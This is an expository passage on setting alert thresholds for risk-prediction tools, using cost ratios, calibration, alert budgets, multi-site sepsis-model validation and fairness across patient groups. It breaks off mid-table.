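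People using a decision curve have to choose the cost ratio first and then check whether the tool beats the alternatives at that ratio. The curve's highest point doesn't identify the best threshold, because the curve falls from left to right as false alerts get more weight, so that point is always at or near the left edge.

### Why the scores must be calibrated

A threshold probability can be applied directly only to calibrated output, meaning that about 8% of cases with a stated risk of 8% turn out to be events. *To do or not to do* (2021), a paper on cost-sensitive decisions, contrasts calibrated probabilities with scores that only rank cases. Epic's sepsis score runs from 0 to 100, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026).

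An ROC curve cannot show whether predicted risks are too high or too low. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every predicted risk by ten. The ranking and the area under the curve stay the same, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer hears that it is 4% and declines the biopsy. If the example tool's predicted risks were ten times too low, a threshold of 7.7% would select only cases with a true risk of 77% or more and catch 47 events instead of 297.

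Stated risks that are too high can make a tool worse than no tool. Developers often give rare events extra weight during training to keep the model from missing them. At a base rate of 4%, a weight of 24 would balance events and non-events but would also multiply the odds in the output by about 24. A stated risk of 7.7% would then correspond to a true risk of roughly 0.3%. With the threshold at 7.7%, the example tool would raise about 5,720 false alerts and 395 true ones per 10,000 cases, for a net benefit of −82, even though the area under its ROC curve would still be 0.92.

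Boulanger found this kind of distortion in the intensive care system described earlier, which combines three models trained with a weight of about 22. The two neural networks ranked patients' five-minute windows about as well as the third model, but their predicted risks were off by 0.33 and 0.37 on average. Combining the three models reduced the average error to about 0.009, and a final calibration step brought it down to 0.001.

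To calibrate a tool, developers fit a rising curve that converts its scores into the event rates observed in cases they did not use for training. The conversion keeps the cases in the same order, so it changes neither the ROC curve nor d′. Developers can then calculate the best threshold directly from the costs instead of searching for it (*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, 2022).

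If the tool's scores are not calibrated, one can try every threshold on past cases and keep the one with the lowest total cost, as *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that this amounts to recalibrating the model and then applying the cost formula. The search still requires a cost ratio, and Wynants and colleagues warn that a threshold found this way can vary between samples, especially small ones.

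### What common shortcuts assume about costs

Many developers choose a threshold without mentioning costs, but each of their usual rules still produces a threshold that is optimal for some cost ratio. The table shows that ratio for each rule, using the example tool and assuming its output is calibrated.

| Rule | Threshold c | Threshold probability | False alerts equal to one miss | Events caught | False alerts |
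|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert at a risk of 50% | 1.59 | 50% | 1 | 111 | 46 |
| Maximize F1 | 1.02 | 24% | 3.1 | 196 | 206 |
| Stated cost ratio of 12 | 0.35 | 7.7% | 12 | 297 | 855 |
| Maximize Youden's index | 0 | 4% | 24 | 337 | 1,523 |
| Catch 90% of events | −0.28 | 2.3% | 42 | 360 | 2,268 |

**A default of 50%** treats the two errors as equally bad, and so does choosing the threshold with the highest reliability, which machine learning researchers usually call "accuracy". Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them. They object that in prostate cancer screening, accuracy gives unnecessary treatment, which can cause erectile dysfunction, the same weight as a missed cancer that may kill.

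The cost ratio implied by a 50% default also depends on the tool's calibration. If training weighted events 24 times as heavily as non-events, a stated risk of 50% corresponds to a true risk of 4%, and the default implies a cost ratio of 24 instead of 1. Smaller distortions can also move the best threshold. In the data that Wynants and colleagues use, a threshold of 31% produced fewer errors than the default or any other threshold. Their figures imply that well over half of the patients with stated risks between 31% and 50% had a malignant tumour.

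**Youden's index** is sensitivity plus specificity, minus 1. Van Calster and colleagues note that maximizing it implicitly sets the threshold probability equal to the base rate. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) explains that the cost of a miss relative to a false positive therefore changes with the population. The index treats one miss as equal to three false positives if 25% of people have a disease, but to only a third of a false positive if 75% have it. Smits doubts that an oncologist would consider a missed lung cancer worse in women than in men because fewer women have the disease.

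Dutta and colleagues calculated the threshold the rule would give for Epic's sepsis model at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Massachusetts. Sepsis occurred in 2.9% of 198,494 hospital visits, so under the rule one miss counts as much as about 33 false alerts. The threshold was 9 out of 100, with a sensitivity of 82% and a PPV of 11%. So many false alerts may be acceptable if an alert leads only to a quick look at the patient. Smits likewise thinks the index can suit screening for a rare disease, where a positive result only sends someone to a doctor, and objects mainly to using it by default.

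**F1** is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and PPV. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that for a calibrated model the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the maximum F1. The example tool reaches an F1 of 0.49, so its threshold probability is 24%. A better tool with a d′ of 3 would reach 0.76 and a threshold of 38%. At that threshold a miss counts as much as 1.6 false alerts instead of 3.1, even though the harm of a miss is the same. A model that cannot tell events from non-events maximizes F1 by alerting on every case. Of the 32 measures that Van Calster and colleagues reviewed, F1 was the only one that neither rewards correct probabilities nor properly separates statistical performance from the costs of errors.

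Van Calster and colleagues see no basis in decision theory for **a fixed sensitivity**, because the resulting number of false alerts depends on the tool and the base rate. Requiring the example tool to catch 90% of events implies that a miss is as bad as 42 false alerts. If the tool's d′ were 3, the same requirement would imply a ratio of about 12. Fixing the false alert rate has the same weakness. Do and colleagues mention a competition that does this, ranking models of sepsis in children by their sensitivity at a fixed maximum false alert rate.

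### An inherited threshold of 0.72

The configuration file for Boulanger's system contained a threshold of 0.72, described as the value that maximizes F1, but nobody had derived it from data. When Boulanger applied it to 160,748 time windows from patients whose data had not been used in training, only 621 windows reached it. The system caught 4.3% of the windows that preceded a deterioration and 12.9% of the stays in which a patient deteriorated.

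Two simple checks would have exposed the error. Lipton and colleagues showed that the F1-maximizing threshold for a calibrated score is half the maximum F1. F1 cannot exceed 1, so that threshold cannot exceed 0.5. A threshold of 0.72 also implies that a false alert is about 2.6 times as bad as a miss, which hardly anyone in intensive care would accept.

The threshold that actually maximized F1 was 0.153. It caught 35% of the positive windows, and 28% of its alerts were true. The resulting F1 was 0.31, and the threshold is close to half of that, as the theory predicts. Boulanger also calculated a threshold by assuming that a miss is five times as bad as a false alert, and got 0.17. The two thresholds are close by coincidence, because F1 does not account for the harm each error causes. Catching 90% of the positive windows would have required a threshold of 0.023, with roughly 12 alerts for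 each true one. That threshold corresponds to treating a miss as about 42 times as bad as a false alert.

The model's ranking and calibration were sound, so the usual tests would not have revealed the fault. Boulanger points out that rarely alerting is also the kind of failure people are least likely to notice.

The cost-based threshold of 0.17 remains right at a new site, whatever the event rate, if the output is calibrated there and the costs are the same. Boulanger concludes that every site must derive its own threshold, because the best value depends on the local event rate and the spread of scores as well as on costs. That is correct for a threshold that maximizes F1 but too strong for a cost-based one. Local checks are still necessary, because costs differ between sites and the output is often no longer calibrated at a new one. A threshold on a raw score must change with the event rate.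 If the base rate in the running example fell from 4% to 2%, the threshold probability would stay at 7.7%, but c would have to rise from 0.35 to 0.70.

The cost ratio must also refer to the alerts that people receive. Boulanger's calculation counts a cost for every five-minute window, but the system can group repeated alerts into one episode, in which case staff bear the cost only once. Boulanger notes that the threshold should be recalculated for episodes, but has not yet recalculated it.

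### Asking people for the cost ratio

Many researchers doubt that anyone can state these costs. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a study of breast irradiation, calls them unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. *Decision curve analysis revisited* accepts the method but describes the ratio as subjective and different for each clinician and patient. Boulanger knows of no empirical estimate for deterioration alerts in cardiac intensive care and offers the ratio of five only as an illustration. Expert bodies also disagree. Wynants and colleagues note that in 2013 American heart associations lowered the risk at which they recommended preventive treatment, and that a later national guideline raised it.

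These objections are right about precision, but they are not a reason to leave costs out. Smits observes that any cut-off is optimal for some cost ratio, whether or not the people who chose it had one in mind. In the running example, a team that picks c = 1 treats a miss as being as bad as 3.2 false alerts, and a team that picks c = 0 treats it as being as bad as 24. Stating the ratio at least lets other people dispute it. Vickers and colleagues also note that nobody can use a model to decide on a biopsy if nobody can say whether a 40% risk of cancer is high or low.

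Nobody needs to put a price on a death or on a nurse's time, because only the ratio matters. The simplest way to get it is to ask how many false alerts people would accept to find one event. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one cancer accepts nine unnecessary ones, so the ratio is 9 and the threshold probability is 10%. Confusing ten biopsies with ten unnecessary biopsies makes little difference here but matters when the numbers are small. Vickers and colleagues also suggest approaching the threshold from both ends. Almost everyone would leave a patient with a 1% risk alone and act at 99%, so the questioner moves to 2% and 98%, and so on, until the doctor is no longer sure.

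Hospital teams often choose from a table instead. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a programme that shows clinicians the number of alerts, the PPV and the sensitivity at several thresholds. This is practical, but totals and averages can mislead. Setting the example tool at c = 0.5 implies a cost ratio of 8.8, because catching the next event would add 8.8 false alerts. The average at that threshold is only 2.3 false alerts per true one, which could be mistaken for a cost ratio of about 2. A better table would show the difference between neighbouring rows, so that the team could judge whether catching 60 more events is worth 882 more false alerts.

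Current practice can put a bound on how much worse a miss is than a false alert. Van Calster and colleagues note that if the default is not to intervene, reasonable thresholds often lie above the base rate. In the running example, if people don't check all 10,000 cases when they have no tool, they are acting as if a miss is less than 24 times as bad as a false alert. Requiring a sensitivity of 90% would contradict that behaviour, because it implies a ratio of 42. The inference fails if they would like to check every case but lack the staff. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* applies similar reasoning to bleeding after tonsil surgery. It considers thresholds from 5% to 20%, because the usual bleeding rate is 0.8–3.5% and doing nothing would be unreasonable at a risk above 20%.

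Wynants and colleagues report that doctors tend to weigh errors differently from patients, whose views ultimately matter more. They recommend asking for an upper and a lower bound rather than a single figure. For ADNEX, discussions with clinicians in several countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%, which correspond to 19 and 1.5 unnecessary operations per malignancy found.

Such disagreement usually matters little if each estimate is within a factor of two of the true ratio. Suppose the true ratio in the running example is 12. A team that believes it is 6 will set c at 0.69, and one that believes it is 24 will set c at 0. Either mistake raises the total cost of errors by only 8 or 9%, because near the best threshold the change in the cost of misses almost offsets the opposite change in the cost of false alerts.

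A range as wide as the one for ADNEX can lead to a poorly chosen threshold. If the true ratio were 19 and a team used 1.5, the total cost for the example tool would be 86% higher than necessary. Flores and colleagues propose comparing models by their average performance over the plausible range only. This helps when people must choose a model before they agree on costs, but it doesn't set the threshold. To do that, people who disagree can compare the results of their preferred settings. In the running example, moving from a ratio of 1.5 to 19 finds about 185 more events a month and adds about 1,190 false alerts.

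## Fitting the number of alerts to the people who must answer them

At the cost-based threshold for the running example (c = 0.35), the tool raises 297 true and 855 false alerts a month, or about 38 a day. The cost formula does not account for whether staff have time to answer that many. If they don't, either the threshold or the number of staff has to go up.

### From staff hours to a threshold

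An alert budget is the number of alerts that staff can answer properly in a given period. To calculate it, a team measures how long staff take to answer an alert and divides the staff hours available by that time. If a check takes 20 minutes and nurses can spare five hours a day, they can answer 15 alerts a day, or 450 a month.

To turn the budget into a threshold, the team can sort a recent month's scores and set the threshold at the 450th highest. They don't need to know which cases were events. For the example tool, this puts c at about 0.95. Rounding up to 1 gives 418 alerts, of which 200 are true. The team should then check how many more events the tool misses under this budget. In this example, it flags 97 fewer events a month than it would at c = 0.35.

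It's best to time true and false alerts separately, because their mix changes with the threshold. If a true alert takes 40 minutes and a false one 10, the average is about 18 minutes at a lenient threshold of c = 0.35 but 24 minutes at a strict threshold of c = 1, where a larger share of alerts are true. A team that used the average from the lenient threshold would overestimate how many alerts it can answer at the strict one.

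The budget is a maximum, and the team doesn't need to reach it. Even if the nurses could answer 2,000 alerts a month, c = 0.35 would still be the better setting, because a lower threshold would add more than 12 false alerts for each additional event detected, and 12 is the most the team considers acceptable. The team should therefore use the stricter of the two thresholds.

### Measuring the burden

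Hospitals often state the burden as alerts per 100 patient-days, where one patient in hospital for one day is one patient-day. It follows from measures already defined:

alerts per 100 patient-days = events per 100 patient-days × sensitivity / PPV

Romero-Brufau and colleagues prefer this rate, or the number needed to evaluate (1 / PPV), to the area under the ROC curve. The area ignores the base rate and includes thresholds that nobody would use because they produce too many false alerts. Of the two illustrative warning scores described earlier, the one with the larger area would produce 16 alerts a day per 100 patients and the other would produce 6. Clinicians can judge whether they could cope with 16 alerts a day, but they cannot judge the workload from an area of 0.93. Romero-Brufau and colleagues also report from experience that staff forget how to respond when there are too few alerts.

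The number needed to evaluate measures the effort per event found, so it can stay the same while the total load grows. Baeyens, Haegdorens and colleagues (2025), in *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)*, give an example from the geriatric wards of three Belgian hospitals. They compared GEWS, which they designed for frail older patients, with the widely used National Early Warning Score (NEWS). Both scores give points for abnormal vital signs. Some alarm rules also trigger an alert when a single vital sign scores the maximum of 3 points, whatever the total.

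| Alarm rule | Alarms per 100 patient-days | True alarms per 100 patient-days | Number needed to evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS of 5 or more, or any single 3 | 17.1 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| GEWS of 4 or more, or any single 3 | 25.0 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| GEWS of 5 or more, or any single 3 | 15.0 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| GEWS of 5 or more | 8.9 | 4.4 | 2.0 |

The first two rules have the same number needed to evaluate, but the second produces almost half as many alarms again.

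Baeyens and colleagues recommend the last rule. They calculate that in a ward with 24 beds, adding the single-3 rule to it would detect one more event every ten days but also set off about 14 more alarms, 13 of them false. The number of extra alarms for each newly detected event is probably higher, because the study counted each set of vital signs separately, and the extra true alarm may concern a patient for whom an earlier alarm had already sounded.

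Moving from the last rule in the table to the second gives a better ratio than 14 alarms per extra true one. It adds 16.1 alarms and 1.9 true ones per 100 patient-days, or about 8 alarms for each extra true one. A 24-bed ward would have six alarms a day instead of two. Baeyens and colleagues consider this reasonable where there are more nurses per patient than in Belgium.

### Agreeing on the budget before building the tool

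Developers usually choose a threshold after they have trained the model. *From Sentiment to Signal* (Martin-Loeches and Cai, 2026) proposes that developers agree on an alert budget with the clinical team before training. In its example, a tool scores each patient in a 20-bed intensive care unit six times a day, which makes 120 scores a day. If 5% of the scores set off an alert, staff receive six alerts a day, and with a PPV of 20%, about five of the six are false.

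Suppose the unit will accept at most two alerts a day and wants at least one in three to be worth acting on. The tool may then alert on no more than 1.7% of scores (2 / 120), and its PPV must be at least 33%. Martin-Loeches and Cai stress that these numbers are illustrative. A suitable budget depends on staffing, how serious a miss is, and whether alerts interrupt people or appear at a fixed point such as a handover.

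The limit of 1.7% determines the threshold. The tool and the base rate then determine whether a third of the alerts are useful. If they aren't, the unit should not use the tool at that setting. Agreeing on both conditions in advance makes it harder to relax them once a team has invested in a model. It also lets the developers train the model to put the right cases at the very top of its ranking. The approach is still a proposal, and Martin-Loeches and Cai expect units to revise their budgets with experience.

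A fixed limit on alerts also allows a fairer comparison between tools. Gim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours*, tested a commercial model on 30,487 intensive care admissions in South Korea. They set it to produce no more alarms per bed-day than a newer version of NEWS with a threshold of 7. In the 12 hours before an arrest, the share of scores above the alarm threshold was 37 percentage points higher for the model than for NEWS.

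That result overstates how much new warning the alerts would give staff. In more than half of the admissions with an arrest, the model's score was already above the threshold when the 12 hours began, typically having first crossed it about three days before the arrest. Any new alerts would also add to an existing load, which Gim and colleagues put at about 187 audible monitor alarms per intensive care bed per day.

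### Keeping the alert rate within a limit

Sorting past scores works for one tool with a stable history. A company that monitors its computer network for attacks may have thousands of detectors, each with a model that changes after every observation. *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (Bridges, Jamieson and Reed, 2017) shows how to limit the alerts from all of them without looking at past scores.

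Each detector has a probability model of normal traffic. For every new observation it calculates a p-value, the probability under the model of an observation at least as unlikely as this one. It alerts if the p-value is no greater than a limit β, so a smaller β is a stricter threshold. If the observations really do follow the model, the chance that a p-value is β or less is at most β. Among N observations, therefore,

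expected number of alerts ≤ β × N

Setting β = M / N keeps the average number of alerts at or below M. This holds for a model of any shape, so the same β works for every detector.

Bridges and colleagues tested the rule on simulated network traffic that included an attack. Their 2,492 detectors produced about 1.57 million scores in 337 minutes, or 4,646 a minute. For a budget of one alert a minute, β is 1 / 4,646, or about 0.0002. With that limit, the detectors raised 0.64 alerts a minute. With two customary limits, 0.02 and 0.003, they raised about 50 and 14 alerts a minute, respectively.

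Sensitivity, measured per network connection, was only 0.4%, compared with 7.6% at β = 0.003. Such low sensitivity is less serious than it sounds because an attack involves many connections, and an analyst may need to notice only one of them.

The limit fails if the model is wrong. On real traffic from an office of about 50 researchers, a different detector should have raised two alerts at β = 0.01 but raised more than 60. Bridges and colleagues point out that such an excess reveals a badly fitting model, but until someone corrects it, analysts would receive more than 30 times the alerts they planned for.

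β can change with the volume of data. In a second version, Bridges and colleagues reset β every minute to the budget divided by the number of scores in the previous minute. This produced 0.43 alerts a minute and spread them more evenly. But the threshold becomes stricter whenever traffic is heavy, which may be when something is wrong. In the test, traffic almost doubled during the attack, and the PPV was 32%, compared with 86% for the fixed β. Bridges and colleagues attribute the drop to how they merged two recordings. They also acknowledge that an attacker could flood the network to suppress alerts, and suggest a separate detector for traffic volume.

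Banks have a similar problem in spreading a fraud team's limited capacity over a whole day. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (Shen and Kurshan, 2020) simulates a team that can process 500 alerts a day and drops the rest. Shen and Kurshan trained a program to choose one of eleven thresholds each hour, using the time of day, the capacity already used, and the fraud caught and missed so far. It learned to be strict early in the day, lenient during business hours and strict again in the evening.

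In card transactions from the last three months of 2016, fraud stopped minus fraud missed came to $334,158 with the program, about 5% more than the $317,247 with the best fixed threshold. (Shen and Kurshan report 6% because they divide the difference by the worst threshold's result.) The best fixed threshold beat the worst by 24%, so choosing a good fixed threshold improved the result more than varying it by the hour. Shen and Kurshan's measure counts false alerts only for the capacity they use up.

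### Bursts and queues

A monthly budget limits only the average number of alerts per day. Suppose the example tool runs during the five hours a day when a nurse is free to answer it. At c = 1 it raises 14 alerts on an average day, within the limit of 15. Even if alerts arrive independently, it will raise more than 15 on about a third of days. Real alerts often cluster, because one problem can set off several. *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study* mentions the need to manage several alerts in rapid succession as a problem with high alert rates in hospitals.

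When alerts arrive faster than staff can check them, they form a queue, and true alerts wait in it behind false ones. If alerts arrive at random, one nurse answers them in order and each takes 20 minutes, queueing theory gives the average wait as

wait = 20 minutes × u / [2 × (1 − u)]

where u is the share of the nurse's available time that alerts take up. The wait is 10 minutes when u is 50%, 40 minutes at 80%, 90 minutes at 90% and more than three hours at 95%. If u reaches 100%, as it would with the full budget of 450, the queue keeps growing.

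At c = 1, u is 93% and alerts wait an average of more than two hours of the nurse's working time, with unanswered alerts carried over to the next day. To cut the average wait to 40 minutes, the team would have to plan for 360 alerts a month, which means raising c to about 1.09 and flagging 14 fewer events. A budget should therefore leave some staff time unused, and more if a delay is dangerous.

There is some evidence that delays in answering alerts affect outcomes. Martin-Loeches and Cai describe an evaluation of a sepsis warning system that monitored 590,736 patients. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the other patients with alerts. The comparison was adjusted but not randomised, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

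Answering the highest-scoring alerts first shortens the wait for most true alerts without changing the threshold. If the work can wait until the end of the day, staff can review the day's 15 highest-scoring cases instead of using a threshold. This keeps the load constant but leaves out some strong cases on days with many of them.

Chemical plants and refineries have separate norms for averages and peaks. The main sources are the American standard ISA-18.2, its international counterpart IEC 62682, and EEMUA 191, a guide by an association of companies that use industrial equipment. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) summarises their targets for one operator:

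| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Average in normal operation | About 1 alarm per 10 minutes |
| Highest acceptable long-term average | About 2 per 10 minutes |
| Peak when the plant is unstable | No more than 10 in 10 minutes |
| Time in an alarm flood (more than 10 in 10 minutes) | Less than 1% |

The average is based on the assumption that an operator needs ten minutes to assess an alarm, act and see the plant respond. Even the permitted peak of ten alarms in ten minutes would therefore create 100 minutes of work and a long queue. The IChemE Safety Centre notes that operators hardly need alarms while a plant is stable, and that most alarm systems fail during upsets, when they would be most useful.

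According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, these targets rest largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees that wrote them, not on experiments. They are achievable, but not easily. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) found that about a third of 37 operator consoles met the target of one alarm per ten minutes, and about another quarter had between one and two. Hospitals and banks have no reason to copy the numbers, since their checks take different amounts of time, but they could also set one limit for the average, another for the peak and a third for the time spent above it.

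### Raising the threshold or hiring reviewers

The reason to set a budget is that an alert helps only if someone answers it. Suppose the team in the running example keeps the cost-based threshold of 0.35 but has time for only 450 of the 1,152 alerts. If nurses answer them in no particular order, they will reach about 116 of the 297 true alerts. With c = 1, they would reach all 200 true alerts. The 0.35 threshold does no harm only if nurses answer the highest-scoring alerts first.

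Relying on a budget alone treats the number of staff as fixed. A manager who learns only that the nurses are keeping up and that almost half of the alerts are true has no reason to hire anyone. But at c = 1 the team is acting as if a miss were only 3.2 times as bad as a false alert, although it considers a miss 12 times as bad. Moving to c = 0.35 would flag 97 more events a month and add 734 alerts, which would take about 245 hours to answer, or two and a half hours of nursing time for each additional event. The team should set the threshold it can staff today and give these figures to whoever decides on staffing.

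Kaiser Permanente, a large American health organisation, limited its alerts and also changed its staffing. Its model estimates the risk that a hospital patient will deteriorate within 12 hours. *Piloting Electronic Medical Record–Based Early Detection of Inpatient Deterioration in Community Hospitals* (Escobar, Turk and colleagues, 2016) describes a trial at two hospitals, where avoiding alert fatigue was the priority. The system issued alerts only every six hours, partly because resources were limited, and staff responded when the risk was 8% or more. This produced an average of two alerts a day at one hospital and four at the other.

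For the other 19 hospitals in northern California, Kaiser kept the 8% threshold but switched to hourly scores. Specially trained nurses working remotely now check each alert against the patient's records before they contact the hospital. *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), by the American government's agency for healthcare quality (AHRQ), adds that each hospital needed the equivalent of 4.2 full-time nurses to respond, enough to keep one on duty at all times if each works 40 hours a week. These nurses must act within three hours, and have consistently done so for more than 90% of alerts.

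*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) reports that an alert threshold of 8% risk produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients and has a sensitivity of 49%. Workload was clearly a consideration, but the threshold is also defensible as a balance between the harm of misses and that of false alerts, since it implies that one miss is as bad as 11.5 false alerts.

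Of the patients who reached the threshold, 15.8% died within 30 days at hospitals where the programme was running, compared with 20.4% at hospitals where it had not yet started. After adjustment for patient differences, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme. The hospitals did not introduce the programme in a fully random order, and the study found no consistent change in treatment that would explain the improvement, so a broader change in hospital culture may have contributed. The study also cannot separate the effect of the threshold from that of the extra nurses.

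Many hospitals could not afford the same arrangement, because they cannot spread the cost of remote nurses over 21 sites as Kaiser does. More recently, Gim and colleagues noted that prediction algorithms have performed worse in clinical use than in development, and that hospitals have had to suppress alerts or change thresholds before staff would tolerate them.

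## Checking the threshold across sites and groups of people

The same score often means a different risk at different hospitals, so a threshold copied from one hospital may not suit another. If the event is less common at the new site, a given score means a lower risk. If staff there order blood tests later or record less, the same patient gets a different score. If events and non-events look more alike there, d′ is lower. The same problems arise between groups of people at a single site.

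### One sepsis model in four health systems

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated version 2 of the Epic sepsis model on 227,091 hospital visits at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare in Georgia and MetroHealth in Cleveland. All four systems had adjusted the model to their own past patients and were using it to alert staff, whereas Tufts ran the standard version silently. For each system, Wong and colleagues found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, counting each visit once.

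| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median lead time before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Median number of scores per patient | 93 | 83 | 16 | 11 |
| Cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

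Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25 would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three.

Sepsis is less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, yet a larger share of MetroHealth's alerts are true because its specificity is much higher. Based on the rates in the table, d′, which measures how well the tool separates patients with sepsis from those without it, is about 1.2 at Michigan, 1.4 at OHSU, 1.8 at Emory and 2.0 at MetroHealth. If Michigan raised its threshold until its specificity matched MetroHealth's 96%, it would catch only about 29% of cases.

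Wong and colleagues suggest that the model detects sepsis present on admission more easily than sepsis that develops during a stay. Michigan and OHSU are specialist centres with more complex patients and longer stays. The model also scored their patients many more times, which created more chances for a false alert.

The measured sensitivity also depends on which sepsis cases are counted. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour without one. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If those cases counted as misses, the sensitivity would fall from 60% to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. An alert could hardly have come early for these patients, but a hospital that counts all its sepsis cases can expect the lower sensitivity.

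Measuring lead time from when staff first suspected sepsis also changes how the sites compare. Wong and colleagues dated suspicion from the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. This change in measurement reduced the median lead time from 10.3 to 3.4 hours at OHSU but only from 7.3 to 7.1 hours at Michigan.

If every score above these thresholds counted as an alert, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours, and 24 to 69 for each one followed by sepsis within four hours. Alerts were most frequent just after admission. A simulated eight-hour muting period substantially reduced the number of alerts, but PPV stayed low.

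A sensitivity of 60% was convenient for comparison, but using the same sensitivity as a target everywhere can imply a different trade-off between misses and false alerts at each hospital. If the scores follow bell curves, a 60% target implies that a miss is about as bad as 15 false alerts at Michigan and 8 at OHSU. Hospitals that agree on how bad a miss is relative to a false alert should share a threshold probability instead.

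### Case mix within one system, and between testing and use

A single health system can need more than one score threshold. In the Mass General Brigham data, Dutta and colleagues found sepsis in 3.9% of visits to academic centres, 2.3% of visits to community hospitals and 0.9% of visits to the smallest hospitals. The threshold that maximized Youden's index was 9 for all visits but 18 for patients admitted from the emergency department.

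In two thirds of all visits, the emergency department sent the patient home, and only 0.3% of these patients had sepsis. They are easy to tell apart from septic patients, so including them makes the tool look better. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, 10% had sepsis and the AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. Even with a threshold of 18, 36% of admitted patients would set off an alert. A hospital could use the higher threshold only after deciding to admit someone, because nobody knows on arrival who will be admitted.

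The base rate also depends on how a site defines the event. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same visits and found rates of 2.9%, 2.0% and 1.2%.

Correcting the threshold for the base rate can solve part of the problem, as an example from oceanography shows. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that searches satellite radar images for a type of underwater wave and sends its detections to experts. The model's PPV was 79% when developers tested it on equal numbers of images with and without waves, but 19% in use, where about one image in twenty shows a wave. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 removed 77% of the false alerts and increased the PPV to 46%, but reduced sensitivity from 96% to 82%.

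Pinelo and colleagues then improved the model and tested it on data in which a realistic 5% of images showed waves. The test predicted a PPV of 93% at a sensitivity of at least 80%. In service, the new model had a PPV of 79% and a sensitivity of 67%. The AUC also fell from 0.993 to 0.933, so the live images were harder to classify than the test images. A test at the right base rate predicts performance much better than a balanced test, but a trial on local cases is still needed.

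Small sites may struggle to run such a trial. With 100 events, a measured sensitivity of 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The two smallest hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' study had a combined 102 sepsis visits in five and a half months, so each would need almost a year to collect 100. Until then, a small hospital could start from the threshold of a site with similar patients, corrected for its own base rate.

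### One threshold for young and old patients

Tuttle and colleagues also divided the Tufts patients by age. At the same threshold of 25, the model caught about a third of sepsis cases in the youngest group and two thirds in the oldest.

| Age | Visits with sepsis | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35% | 99% | 23% | 0.87 |
| 34–69 | 2.7% | 59% | 91% | 16% | 0.86 |
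| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67% | 68% | 14% | 0.75 |

Only 54 patients under 34 had sepsis, so the tool's true sensitivity for this age group could be from about 24% to 49%. Even the top of that range is well below the figure for the oldest group.

If a miss is as bad as 12 false alerts, the threshold for young patients should be somewhat lower, but not low enough to equalise sensitivity across age groups. Lowering it slightly from 25 would add about 8 false alerts for each extra case found in the youngest group, compared with 15 in the middle group and 13 in the oldest. Lowering it until sensitivity in the youngest group reached 67% would find about 17 more cases but raise about 360 more false alerts, or 21 for each extra case. These estimates assume that scores follow a bell-shaped distribution.

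Different measures can also lead to different conclusions about the same groups. Tuttle and colleagues judged performance similar across races, and both sensitivity (63% for white patients, 60% for Black patients) and PPV (14% and 16%) support that. But 15% of white patients without sepsis set off a false alert, compared with 6% of Black patients without sepsis.

Wong and colleagues' fairness audit found that performance closely followed the sepsis rate in groups defined by age, sex, race and ethnicity, with no major exceptions. But the audit compared sepsis rates, typical scores and AUCs, none of which shows how many events a particular threshold misses in each group.

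Both studies count sepsis only if staff ordered cultures and antibiotics, so patients whose sepsis staff overlook are counted as not having it. If staff overlook sepsis more often in one group, the tool's sensitivity in that group will look better than it is. An audit would need an independent review of patient records to detect this.

### Why the fairness criteria conflict

A team that wants to treat groups equally can use one threshold for everyone, or choose thresholds that equalise sensitivity, the false alert rate or PPV. These aims conflict when base rates differ, because PPV also depends on the base rate. Two groups with the same sensitivity and false alert rate will then have different PPVs, unless the tool makes no false alerts.

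Suppose the 10,000 cases in the running example come from two groups of 5,000. Group A has 300 events (6%) and group B has 100 (2%), and the tool has a d′ of 2 in both. The table compares three rules, assuming that a miss is as bad as 12 false alerts.

| Rule | Group | Sensitivity | False alert rate | PPV | True alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score (c = 0.35) | A | 74% | 9% | 35% | 223 | 419 |
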